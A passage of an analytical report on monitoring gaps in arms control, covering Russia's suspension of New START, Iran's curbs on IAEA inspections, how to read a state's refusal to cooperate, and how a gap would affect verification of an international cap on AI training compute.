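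From spring 2020 until the suspension, each side sent roughly 80 notifications a month. At that rate, Russia would have sent about 3,000 more before the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia also skipped six twice-yearly database updates. American analysts could therefore still look up where a missile had been in late 2022, but they could not learn through the treaty where it had moved since.

On the day of Putin's speech, the foreign ministry promised that Russia would strictly observe the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for the life of the treaty. Five weeks later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, described this as "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill". On that view, Russia no longer had a legal duty to respect the limits and could stop at any time without giving the three months' notice that withdrawal required.

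Russia also continued to announce its missile launches, under a separate agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988. Each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and names the launch and impact areas, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The Arms Control Association cited launches by both countries in April 2023, about a week apart, as an example of why these notices mattered. The notices give no information about the warheads on missiles that stay in their silos.

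### The legal argument over suspension

New START had no suspension clause, but general treaty law sometimes allows a party to suspend a treaty without one. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose.

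Russia accused the United States of a material breach. Its longest-standing complaint was about converted American weapons, including 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. On 1 March 2023 the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so counting the disputed 97 would have put it well over the limit.

The United States rejected the charge. Outsiders cannot easily judge the engineering, but Russia had made the same charge for years and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, which weakens its case.

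Russia's other legal argument was that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. The foreign ministry said the United States now wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. This, it said, contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble, without which Russia would not have signed. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* quotes the ministry's statement at length. The ministry also objected to opening bases to American inspectors when Ukraine had tried to strike them with what Russia called obvious American help.

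The Vienna Convention makes this argument hard to win. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. A state also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of an international obligation to the other party. Russia's duties in 2023 were the same as in 2010: it had to stay under the same limits, share data and admit a few small teams each year. The hostility it described had also grown mainly in response to its invasion of Ukraine. The attacks on its bases were a security problem, but they were a better reason to delay visits to those bases than to stop sending data.

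Because the United States considered the suspension invalid, it treated every notification Russia failed to send as a further breach. No court ruled on the dispute. The United States had the stronger case, but this did not get Russia to resume sending the data.

A state can respond to a breach with countermeasures, withholding something it owes the other side to induce that side to comply again. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and the treaty stays in force throughout. A senior official in the Biden administration said the United States could take such steps "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves". This distinction was useful to Washington because suspending the treaty too would have released Russia from the obligations Washington was accusing it of breaking.

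### The American countermeasures

The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the four countermeasures Washington took. The United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

The United States first withheld its data at the exchange due on 30 March 2023. American officials had offered to continue the exchanges despite the suspension, and withheld their data only after Russia said it would not provide any, according to Lee (2023), in *America and Russia have stopped sharing nuclear weapons data*. On 15 May the United States published its totals anyway: 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. These totals showed that the declared American forces were within the limits, but Russia no longer received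 the detailed breakdown it needed to check them against its satellite images of each base.

The other three measures took effect on 1 June. Under one of them, the United States stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of American missiles and launchers. It had continued to send these notifications for three months after Russia stopped sending its own, perhaps to give Russia time to change its mind. The State Department explained that most notifications mainly helped each side check the other, especially in combination with inspections. Without inspections, the notifications had become less useful to Russia, although they still showed where American weapons were.

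The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews, refused pending applications, and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft. This had little practical effect on inspections, because Russia had not announced one in the United States since 25 February 2020. But American officials had spent ten months pointing out that Russian inspectors had visas and could come at any time. After 1 June they could no longer say so, and Russia's complaint that its inspectors could not travel to the United States, which had been weak in August 2022, became accurate.

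The last measure concerned telemetry from missile tests. The parties had to agree in the commission each year on how many launches the exchange would cover. Russia refused to meet, so there was no agreed number, and the State Department argued that the United States did not have to provide telemetry unilaterally. The United States called withholding the data a countermeasure, but it would probably have withheld the data even without that justification.

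The United States kept to the central limits. It also continued to notify Russia of missile launches under the 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices reduce the risk of a false alarm, so withholding them would have endangered Americans as well as Russians. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted the administration to plan for Russia exceeding the limits, with options including the deployment of more US nuclear forces. The Pentagon saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture and no reason to change the US posture.

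The countermeasures failed to bring Russia back into compliance, if that was their purpose. The Russian embassy dismissed the American statements as unrelated to the real causes of the crisis, according to TASS's *US remarks about New START have nothing to do with real causes*. Russia had already decided that it could do without American data and inspections, so the threat of losing them gave it little reason to return. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also justified the countermeasures more simply by saying that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to observe. They did achieve that, and the United States lost little by them because Russia had already stopped providing everything that Washington withheld in return.

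### What satellites can see

Once Russia stopped sending data, the United States relied largely on its own intelligence, and then Russia did the same. Satellites are good at finding missile silos because silos stay in one place and take months of visible digging to build. In 2021, researchers found at least 250 new silos under construction in China. The Federation of American Scientists, one of the groups that found them, warned that nobody outside China knew how many of the silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry.

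Submarines are harder to follow but fairly easy to count. Each has a fixed number of launch tubes and must return to port, where satellite photographs can show whether it is under repair. Satellites cannot track submarines under water, but this matters little for counting launchers, because building a new missile submarine takes years of work in a known shipyard.

Heavy bombers usually park in the open at a few bases, so satellites can count them and can often see when an attack has destroyed some. But the weapons they would carry are kept in storage buildings. Missiles on road-mobile launchers are harder to track because the vehicles move between garages, forests and repair plants. These movements used to be reported in notifications. Without them, an analyst who finds a garage empty may not know whether the launcher is on patrol, under repair or at another base.

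Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile because a nose cone covers them and the missile sits inside a closed silo, submarine tube or canister. From above, a missile with one warhead looks the same as a missile of the same type with four. A satellite might photograph a crane and a convoy at an open silo, but crews also use these vehicles for routine maintenance. Sensors can observe how many objects a missile releases during a test flight, but this shows only what that type of missile can carry, not what the missile in a particular silo is carrying.

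### Estimates without Russian data

The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes annual estimates of nuclear forces, has reported a steady increase in Russia's deployed warheads since 2022. That year, the State Department thought Russia was probably still under the limit. The estimates below come from a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Rusia și-a crescut pentru al patrulea an consecutiv numărul bombelor nucleare*.

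| Year | SIPRI's estimate of deployed Russian warheads | Russia's own declaration under New START |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,570 | 1,326 (March) |
| 2022 | 1,588 | 1,549 (September) |
| 2023 | 1,674 | None |
| 2024 | 1,710 | None |
| 2025 | 1,718 | None |
| 2026 | 1,796 | None |

SIPRI counts warheads differently from the treaty, so its figures, which are all above 1,550, do not mean that Russia broke the limit. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. SIPRI's total for 2026 includes 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, which leaves 200 for bombers. Russia had about 50 deployed bombers in 2022. If it still had that many in 2026, counting by the treaty's rules would reduce SIPRI's total to about 1,650.

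That is still about 100 over the limit, and SIPRI normally dates its estimates to January, when New START was in force. But the figure is not precise enough to show a violation, because SIPRI has to assume how many warheads each type of missile carries. If one missile in five carried one warhead fewer than assumed, the total would be within the limit.

Russia's earlier declarations show roughly how large the error can be. If SIPRI's totals for 2020 and 2022 also included about 200 weapons for bombers, the same adjustment would give roughly 1,420 and 1,440 warheads. Russia declared 1,326 and 1,549, so the adjusted estimates would be about 100 too high for 2020 and about 100 too low for 2022. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the estimates and declarations describe different months. Even so, an adjusted estimate of 1,650 for early 2026 could mean that Russia was just within the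 limit or that it was 200 warheads above it.

The increase is more believable than the exact total, because SIPRI's figures rose every year after 2022. But SIPRI counted 1,950 deployed Russian warheads in 2017, more than it did after three years without treaty data. The 2026 estimates also suggest that Russia had not loaded its missiles to the maximum, since its land-based missiles could have carried 1,092 warheads instead of 892. A large, rapid build-up would probably have produced visible signs, such as unusual activity at many silos at once, but an increase of 50 or 100 warheads could easily have gone unnoticed.

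The American government has better satellite imagery than SIPRI, as well as other sources of intelligence, so its estimates may be more accurate. But Russia can dispute these estimates more easily than it could dispute inspectors' counts. Russian escorts stood beside the American inspectors as they counted, whereas the United States may be unable to publish the evidence for an intelligence estimate without revealing how it got it.

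### Putin's offer of another year

New START was due to end on 5 February 2026, and the parties had already used the only extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, so it would have continued the arrangement in place since 2023, in which each side said it was observing the limits but neither could fully check the other's claim.

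Moscow says Washington never replied, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which draws on the Russian state broadcaster RT. The treaty expired without a replacement. That month, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would push for three-way talks with Russia and China. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the American position as a preference for a "better" agreement that included China.

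Accepting the offer would have had little downside for the United States in the short term. American forces were below the warhead limit at the last published count, and a one-year promise would have given the two sides time to negotiate without either adding weapons. Even an unverified limit can be useful if satellites would detect a large violation.

The case against accepting the offer was that the United States could not verify Russia's warhead count and that the offer did not cover China. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at 620 warheads, only 34 of them deployed, but China is building quickly. In 2022 the Pentagon warned that by the 2030s the United States would face two major nuclear powers for the first time. Another year under the limits would have delayed American planners if they believed they would soon need more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Otherwise, the United States gave up a modest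 restraint on Russia and gained nothing in return.

Russia also had reasons to want the limits. If both countries loaded their missiles and bombers as fully as possible, the United States would have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate that Bugos reported in 2023. Russia had stopped the inspections three and a half years before the treaty ended, but in July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, its envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the end of the treaty on American readiness to use this spare capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

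### No limits and no talks

New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear forces without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, or hiding weapons from them, ended too. Russia had promised to observe the limits only for the life of the treaty. The separate agreements on launches and exercises did not expire with it.

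In October 2026 Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, called the situation "extremely dangerous" and said talks should start urgently. He added that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. France had made this issue harder to negotiate in March, when President Emmanuel Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S.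 to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and this may have been the most promising sign. But Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may not have dropped the demand.

The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков*. On 2 December Peskov said relations with Washington had made no progress at all, Glavred's *У Кремлі поскаржилися на глухий кут у відносинах із Вашингтоном* reported.

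If talks begin, the negotiators will have little recent information. American inspectors last counted warheads in Russia in early 2020, and the last Russian database dates from September 2022.

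## What a withdrawal of cooperation signals

When Iran and Russia stopped cooperating with inspectors, the other parties had to decide what the refusal meant. A state that wants better terms calls for a different response than a state that is hiding weapons.

A state that stops cooperating with inspectors may be pressing for a concession or protesting over a dispute that has little to do with the agreement. It may fear that inspections will show an enemy what to attack. Or it may want the inspectors gone so that it can cheat. The table lists the evidence one would expect to see for each explanation.

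| Reading | When the state acts | What it says about a return | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining pressure | At a deadline or before talks | Names a price and keeps the damage repairable | Enough monitoring to have more to cut later |
| Protest at another dispute | Soon after the event it objects to | Asks for changes outside the agreement | Arrangements that it finds useful itself |
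| Fear of exposing targets | After an attack or a serious threat | Will return when the threat ends | Access to sites that an attacker already knows well |
| Cover for cheating | Before the hidden work begins | Offers future access but not the missing records | Monitoring that would not detect the cheating |

A state can have several of these motives at once. A cheating state can also imitate the other patterns, for instance by waiting for a dispute and then blaming it for the withdrawal. So the tests can make cheating look more or less likely, but they cannot rule it out.

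### Iran in 2021 and 2022

Iran's first curb on IAEA monitoring looked like bargaining. The December 2020 law included a demand and a deadline, and Iran could later offer the sealed recordings in a trade.

In June 2022 Iran cut off monitoring equipment on the day the IAEA's Board censured it. Naar reports in *Iran is removing ‘basically all’ monitoring equipment imposed by nuclear deal* that the AEOI then published video of its workers cutting power to two cameras. A state that only wanted to hide something would have had little reason to publish such a video. Iran also chose a target unrelated to the censure. Davenport pointed out that losing the cameras did not affect the investigation of Iran's older nuclear work, but did complicate the talks on restoring the JCPOA. Iran took away something Western governments wanted, which suggests that it meant to apply pressure as well as to protest.

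Iran's choice of which monitoring to end is consistent with both bargaining and concealment. Iran kept the safeguards monitoring, which left it more to cut later, but it ended the monitoring most likely to reveal a secret enrichment plant.

The length of the gap in camera monitoring is harder to explain as bargaining. A threat to destroy information gives a state the most leverage before the state carries it out. Once the cameras had been off for about a year, the IAEA could no longer reconstruct what it had missed, and Iran had much less to offer. Iran may have expected a deal sooner, or it may have valued keeping its workshops unmonitored more than anything it was likely to get for restoring the cameras.

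### Russia's changing reasons

Russia gave several reasons for refusing inspections. In August 2022 it cited flights, visas and the pandemic. When it called off the commission meeting that November, it accused the United States of "toxicity and animosity", according to The Moscow Times (2023). In January 2023 Ryabkov said it was "very strange" to demand inspections after Ukraine had tried to strike Russia's long-range aviation sites, allegedly with American help (Republic World). By early February he was calling arms control "a hostage" to the decline in relations, which he blamed on Washington.

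Russia's reasons may have changed partly because the war did, but Russia had already undercut its travel complaints by cancelling the meeting. At least one later complaint is also doubtful. In a speech published by the Kremlin (2023), Putin said the United States had ignored or rejected Russia's repeated applications to inspect American sites. But under New START, parties announced inspections rather than applying for them, and according to the United States, Russia had announced none since February 2020. Putin may have been referring to visas and flight clearances.

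Russia's suspension of New START seems better explained as a protest over the war in Ukraine, perhaps with some hope of frightening Western governments, than as bargaining. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, argued that Russia was threatening an arms race to force concessions over Ukraine, although Russia's weaker economy would suffer more from one. The Russian Foreign Ministry did say the decision was reversible if Washington worked towards "general de-escalation". But the United States was never likely to abandon Ukraine in return for eighteen inspections a year.

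Russia kept sending launch notices, which protect Russia too, but ended the monitoring that would have helped reveal extra warheads. That choice does not settle whether Russia was cheating. A state hiding warheads would have done the same, but the State Department had thought Russia was probably within the warhead limit.

### When inspections expose targets

Fear of attack can lead an honest state to refuse inspections that would clear it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem, in which one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Greater openness makes the second state more likely to catch the first cheating, but it may also reveal weaknesses that the second could exploit in a war.

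An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. They must also reveal so little militarily useful information that the inspecting side would still rather keep the agreement than attack or build up its own forces. The first requirement sets a minimum for the chance that inspections detect cheating, and the second sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

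Suppose that deterring a cheater takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any inspections that give more than a 50 per cent chance would also tempt the inspecting side to attack. Then no inspection scheme will work, even if both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race. In the model, if openness carries no military risk, the two states can always reach an agreement, because they can keep adding inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

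Coe and Vaynman use their model to explain why agreements are rare, but it can also help explain why one breaks down. If the inspecting side becomes more willing to attack, the host state can safely allow less monitoring. That limit may fall below the minimum needed to verify compliance, even though the host has changed nothing at its own sites.

In Iraq in the 1990s, outsiders misread this kind of refusal. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while UN inspectors searched for his weapons, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office or his palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq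 had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Iran made a similar complaint in 2021, when it suggested that the attackers at Karaj had used the IAEA's cameras. The argument was weak at the time because the agency had no recent footage to leak and Iran later let it install cameras at two new workshops.

By November 2026 Iran had a stronger case for withholding cooperation. It had suffered two rounds of attacks, and the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported Iran's argument that inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's Board, and help it plan strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran also asked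 the agency to keep its work confidential.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could solve the problem by revealing only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust the inspectorate. The IAEA tells its Board much more, including how much uranium it has verified and which plants it has visited. Board members need this detail to judge Iran's programme, but some of it could also help them choose targets.

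Coe and Vaynman had thought the JCPOA handled the trade-off sensibly because it provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have learned more that would be useful in a war. But in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the civilian plants. The attackers did not need inspectors to find Natanz or Fordow, whose locations had been public for years. Still, Iran now has reason to assume that any site with enriched uranium is a military target, whatever its legal status.

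Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium is the hardest case to interpret. If Iran declared where it was, inspectors could measure it, but an enemy could also bomb it. Iran's silence is equally consistent with fearing another attack and with having set some uranium aside for a weapon. Its decision to keep admitting inspectors to the Bushehr power plant also fits both explanations, because the plant's location is already known and it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

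Iran has also kept some bargaining power. In November 2026, its ambassador told the Board that Iran would judge each inspection request case by case, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, a report by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. He added that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used it. The IAEA rejects that claim, but by making it Iran kept suspension available as a further step.

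The trade-off explains Russia's conduct less well. New START's inspection rules protected secrets such as warhead designs. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took a similar approach, and Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Russia and the United States had inspected each other under New START for nine years without either concluding that openness was too dangerous.

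Fear for its bombers may have hardened Russia's refusal to allow inspections, but it was probably not the original reason. When the Russian Foreign Ministry stopped inspections in August 2022, it did not mention attacks, and it closed every site, including the missile bases. The war did create a new risk at the bomber bases, because an inspector might have noticed air defences or guard routines that would help Ukraine plan a strike. In February 2023 Ryabkov said American inspectors would be travelling deep into Russia as "representatives of a party to the conflict" (TASS's *Hard to imagine US inspecting Russian military sites amid Ukraine conflict*).

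### How suspicious a refusal should look

When a state refuses to cooperate, the other parties need to judge how likely it is to be cheating. Bayes' rule shows how much the refusal should change that probability. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates for Iran or Russia.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 states under inspection are cheating, and 60 of the cheaters withdraw cooperation. The probability that a withdrawing state is cheating depends on how many honest states also withdraw.

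| Honest states that withdraw | Cheaters withdrawing | Honest states withdrawing | Chance that a withdrawing state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent, because they have a grievance | 60 | 270 | 60 in 330, or about 18 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 | 45 | 60 in 105, or about 57 per cent |

Cheating states behave the same way in both rows, but a state that refuses is much more likely to be honest than cheating in the first row and more likely to be cheating in the second.

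A public grievance makes a withdrawal of cooperation harder to interpret because an honest state might withdraw over it and a cheater might use it as an excuse. Outsiders can often confirm that the grievance is real. American sanctions hurt Iran, for example, and Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases. But this does not show that the grievance caused the refusal. The inspecting side also makes refusals less informative when it creates new grievances. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, even an honest Iranian government might have refused access to its uranium, so the refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it would have been before them.

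The result also depends on the assumption that 60 per cent of cheaters withdraw. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that openly expels inspectors before arming invites an immediate response, while one that cheats in secret may gain time. Clever cheaters might therefore keep cooperating. If only 20 per cent of cheaters withdrew, along with 30 per cent of honest states, the chance that a withdrawing state was cheating would be about 7 per cent, and withdrawal would be mild evidence of honesty.

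The other parties can learn more by offering to deal with the stated grievance. If 80 per cent of the cheaters among the 330 states in the first row reject such an offer, but only 20 per cent of the honest states do, then 48 cheaters and 54 honest states reject it. The chance that a state is cheating therefore rises from 18 to about 47 per cent if it rejects the offer.

The IAEA made roughly this kind of offer when it proposed examining the Isfahan enrichment plant's design in Tehran rather than at the site. Such an offer is a good test only if it removes the state's actual worry. Iran did not accept, which makes bomb damage a less convincing excuse. That does less to weaken the claim that Iran fears another attack, because the design information would also help an attacker.

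### What the replies achieved

The other parties responded in several ways, some meant to restore access and others to deny the host state a benefit or reduce what it could build.

| Reply | Effect on access | What else it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Censure of Iran, June 2020 | Iran let inspectors take samples at two sites | Helped the investigation into old nuclear work |
| Threat to censure Iran over Karaj, late 2021 | Iran allowed new cameras in December | Avoided a vote during the JCPOA talks |
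| Censure of Iran, June 2022 | Iran had the JCPOA cameras removed | Showed wide support for the IAEA |
| American countermeasures against Russia, 2023 | None | Denied Russia most American treaty data |
| UN sanctions on Iran, restored September 2025 | Iran declared the Cairo understanding over | Restored the legal ban on enrichment |
| Attacks on Iran, June 2025 and February 2026 | Inspectors left, and the bombed sites stayed closed | Destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges in June 2025 |

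Censure, or the threat of it, worked when the Board wanted something small and specific and Iran still hoped to gain from talks. The United States also tried withholding talks from Russia, saying in September 2022 that resuming inspections was "the first step" towards new arms control negotiations (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The prospect of talks gave Russia little reason to concede, since it was about to cancel a meeting under the existing treaty.

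Sanctions and force did more to limit Iran's resources than to reopen its sites. In November 2026 Rubio said military action was unnecessary because American economic pressure was causing Iran so much pain. He counted it as a victory if Iran lacked the money or equipment for a nuclear weapon, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The attacks destroyed equipment but also left the United States and Israel less certain about the uranium that Iran's remaining centrifuges could enrich.

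### Should penalties come early?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States reacts too slowly. In its view, American officials are so keen to protect the negotiating process that they are "loath to call out" violations and keep observing agreements long after the other side has stopped.

Both cases offer some evidence that governments are slow to respond when a state withdraws cooperation. Western governments decided not to censure Iran in September 2021, and Iran turned inspectors away at Karaj two weeks later. After Russia closed its sites to inspectors, the United States waited more than seven months before withholding any data. Delay does the most harm when inspectors are tracking an ongoing activity such as centrifuge production.

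An early penalty could also make refusals easier to interpret, because fewer honest states will curb inspections over minor grievances if doing so reliably brings a penalty. This moves the example above from the first row towards the second. In June 2022, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that the authority of the whole safeguards system was at stake. Other states would have noticed if Iran had ignored the agency's questions for years and the Board had not responded.

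The case against early penalties rests mainly on how Iran responded to the Board's resolutions. It reacted to the June 2022 censure the same day. On 20 November 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand more information and access, and Iran formally ended the Cairo understanding that day. Iran's mission in Vienna later blamed the resolution and European pressure for the understanding's collapse. After two more resolutions in 2026, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider's *AP*. War and sanctions may have influenced that appeal more than the Board did.

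Iran responded to the resolutions quickly, which is good evidence that they affected when it acted but weaker evidence that it would have kept cooperating without them. Iran blocked access to Karaj even though the Board had just held back from passing a resolution, and Russia closed its sites to inspectors more than five months before the State Department found it noncompliant.

How a state responds to a penalty may depend largely on what cooperation it can still withdraw. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras that its safeguards agreement did not require, so it could retaliate quickly while claiming to meet its basic obligations. Before voting, the Board could have tried to protect those cameras, or at least prepared for their loss. The earlier threat over Karaj gave Iran a few weeks to avoid a penalty by taking one practical step. This worked only once, when Iran still hoped for sanctions relief,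 but it is a better model for an early penalty than a vote that leaves the state nothing to gain by complying.

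## What a monitoring gap would hide in AI

Monitoring an agreement to limit AI development would depend on the cooperation of host states as much as the IAEA's cameras and New START's inspections did. Suppose states agree to cap training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Inspectors know where the large data centres are and monitor what the chips in them do. Then one host state shuts the inspectors out for three months.

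The size of the cap affects how much that gap matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in 2024.

### What inspectors could check when they returned

| What inspectors track | Stock or flow | What they could recover after a gap |
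|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared data centres | Stock | Nearly everything, by counting chips and matching serial numbers |
| Chips elsewhere | Stock | An estimate from production and sales records |
| What the chips computed | Flow | Little, unless a recording device kept running |
| Models trained | Flow | Only what the host state shows them or fails to hide |
| Copies of models | Flow | Almost nothing |
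| Research | Flow | Fragments, from interviews and documents |

Chips in declared data centres, like the sealed containers of uranium, can be recounted after a monitoring gap. The recount would show how many are missing, and serial numbers would show which ones, but inspectors would not know what the missing chips had been computing.

Inspectors would also know more about how many new chips a state could have acquired than the IAEA knew about Iran's new centrifuges. Iran made its centrifuge parts in its own workshops, but most states cannot make advanced AI chips, because the industry depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could keep counting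 those companies' output after a distant host state had closed its data centres to inspection. This would work less well against smuggling, or against a state with its own chip factories.

Inspectors would find the first count of AI chips the hardest. The research group Epoch AI has found the facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If inspectors had not found those chips before a monitoring gap, they would have no baseline for them afterwards.

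### Accounting for chip-hours

A register of chips does not show how the chips were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre records all its work, and inspectors check the record, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data centre complies if the unexplained computing hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

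The arithmetic below assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second in training, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours.

| H100 chips | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Compute possible in 90 days, compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | 311 times the cap |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | 31 times |
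| 1,000 | About 29 days | 3 times |
| 100 | About 9½ months | 31 per cent |
| 16 | About 5 years | 5 per cent |

A data centre with 1,000 chips has 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for a little over two-thirds of them to rule out a prohibited run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent. Inspectors could therefore account for almost all of a large data centre's chip-hours and still miss a prohibited run.

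Servicing Iran's cameras every three months was tolerable because they recorded between visits, and because Iran would have needed many more months to turn extra centrifuge parts into a weapon. The same interval could work for a recording device in a data centre, but only if the device never failed. If it stopped for seven hours in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the chips could pass the cap unrecorded. Without recording, visits every three months would be enough only for sites with fewer than about 320 chips. A yearly visit would be more than enough for a group of 16 chips.

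A continuous record is harder to arrange than a visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as possible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An agreement that began soon might therefore have gaps in monitoring between visits even if every state cooperated.

One proposed recording method would work somewhat like Iran's sealed footage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures all the traffic in and out of a data centre and computes timestamped hashes of it, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the hashes.

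Inspectors could keep these hashes themselves, since a well-designed hash does not reveal the data behind it. That would improve on the arrangement in Iran, where all the recordings stayed in the country. But the host state would still hold the data. If it deleted the data, inspectors could prove that traffic had passed at a certain time but not what it contained. If it unplugged the device, there would be no hashes for the time it was disconnected.

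Passing the cap would not by itself give a state a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and wanted a margin for later improvements. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach that level, so a three-month gap would be much less serious. The higher cap leaves more time to detect a violation, but a state that crossed it would be closer to dangerous capabilities.

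### What satellites and power records still show

While inspectors were shut out, the other parties would have to rely largely on satellites and intelligence. Satellites are good at finding large data centres because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts and need a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

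Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. This was a single test on sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if those sites were actively concealed. A site with 1,000 chips would be hard to find even without concealment, and it could exceed the lower cap in a month.

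Power records are also of limited use. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A data centre using 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A host state could also order electricity companies to stop sharing their records. Of the physical detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten examine closely, only satellites need no cooperation on the ground.

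Satellites would still show whether a known data centre was growing, and perhaps whether it was running, but not what it was computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can observe each other's investment in chips and power supply in broad terms, but cannot reliably learn the details of the computations. The same chips can be used to train a prohibited model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and all three use a lot of power.

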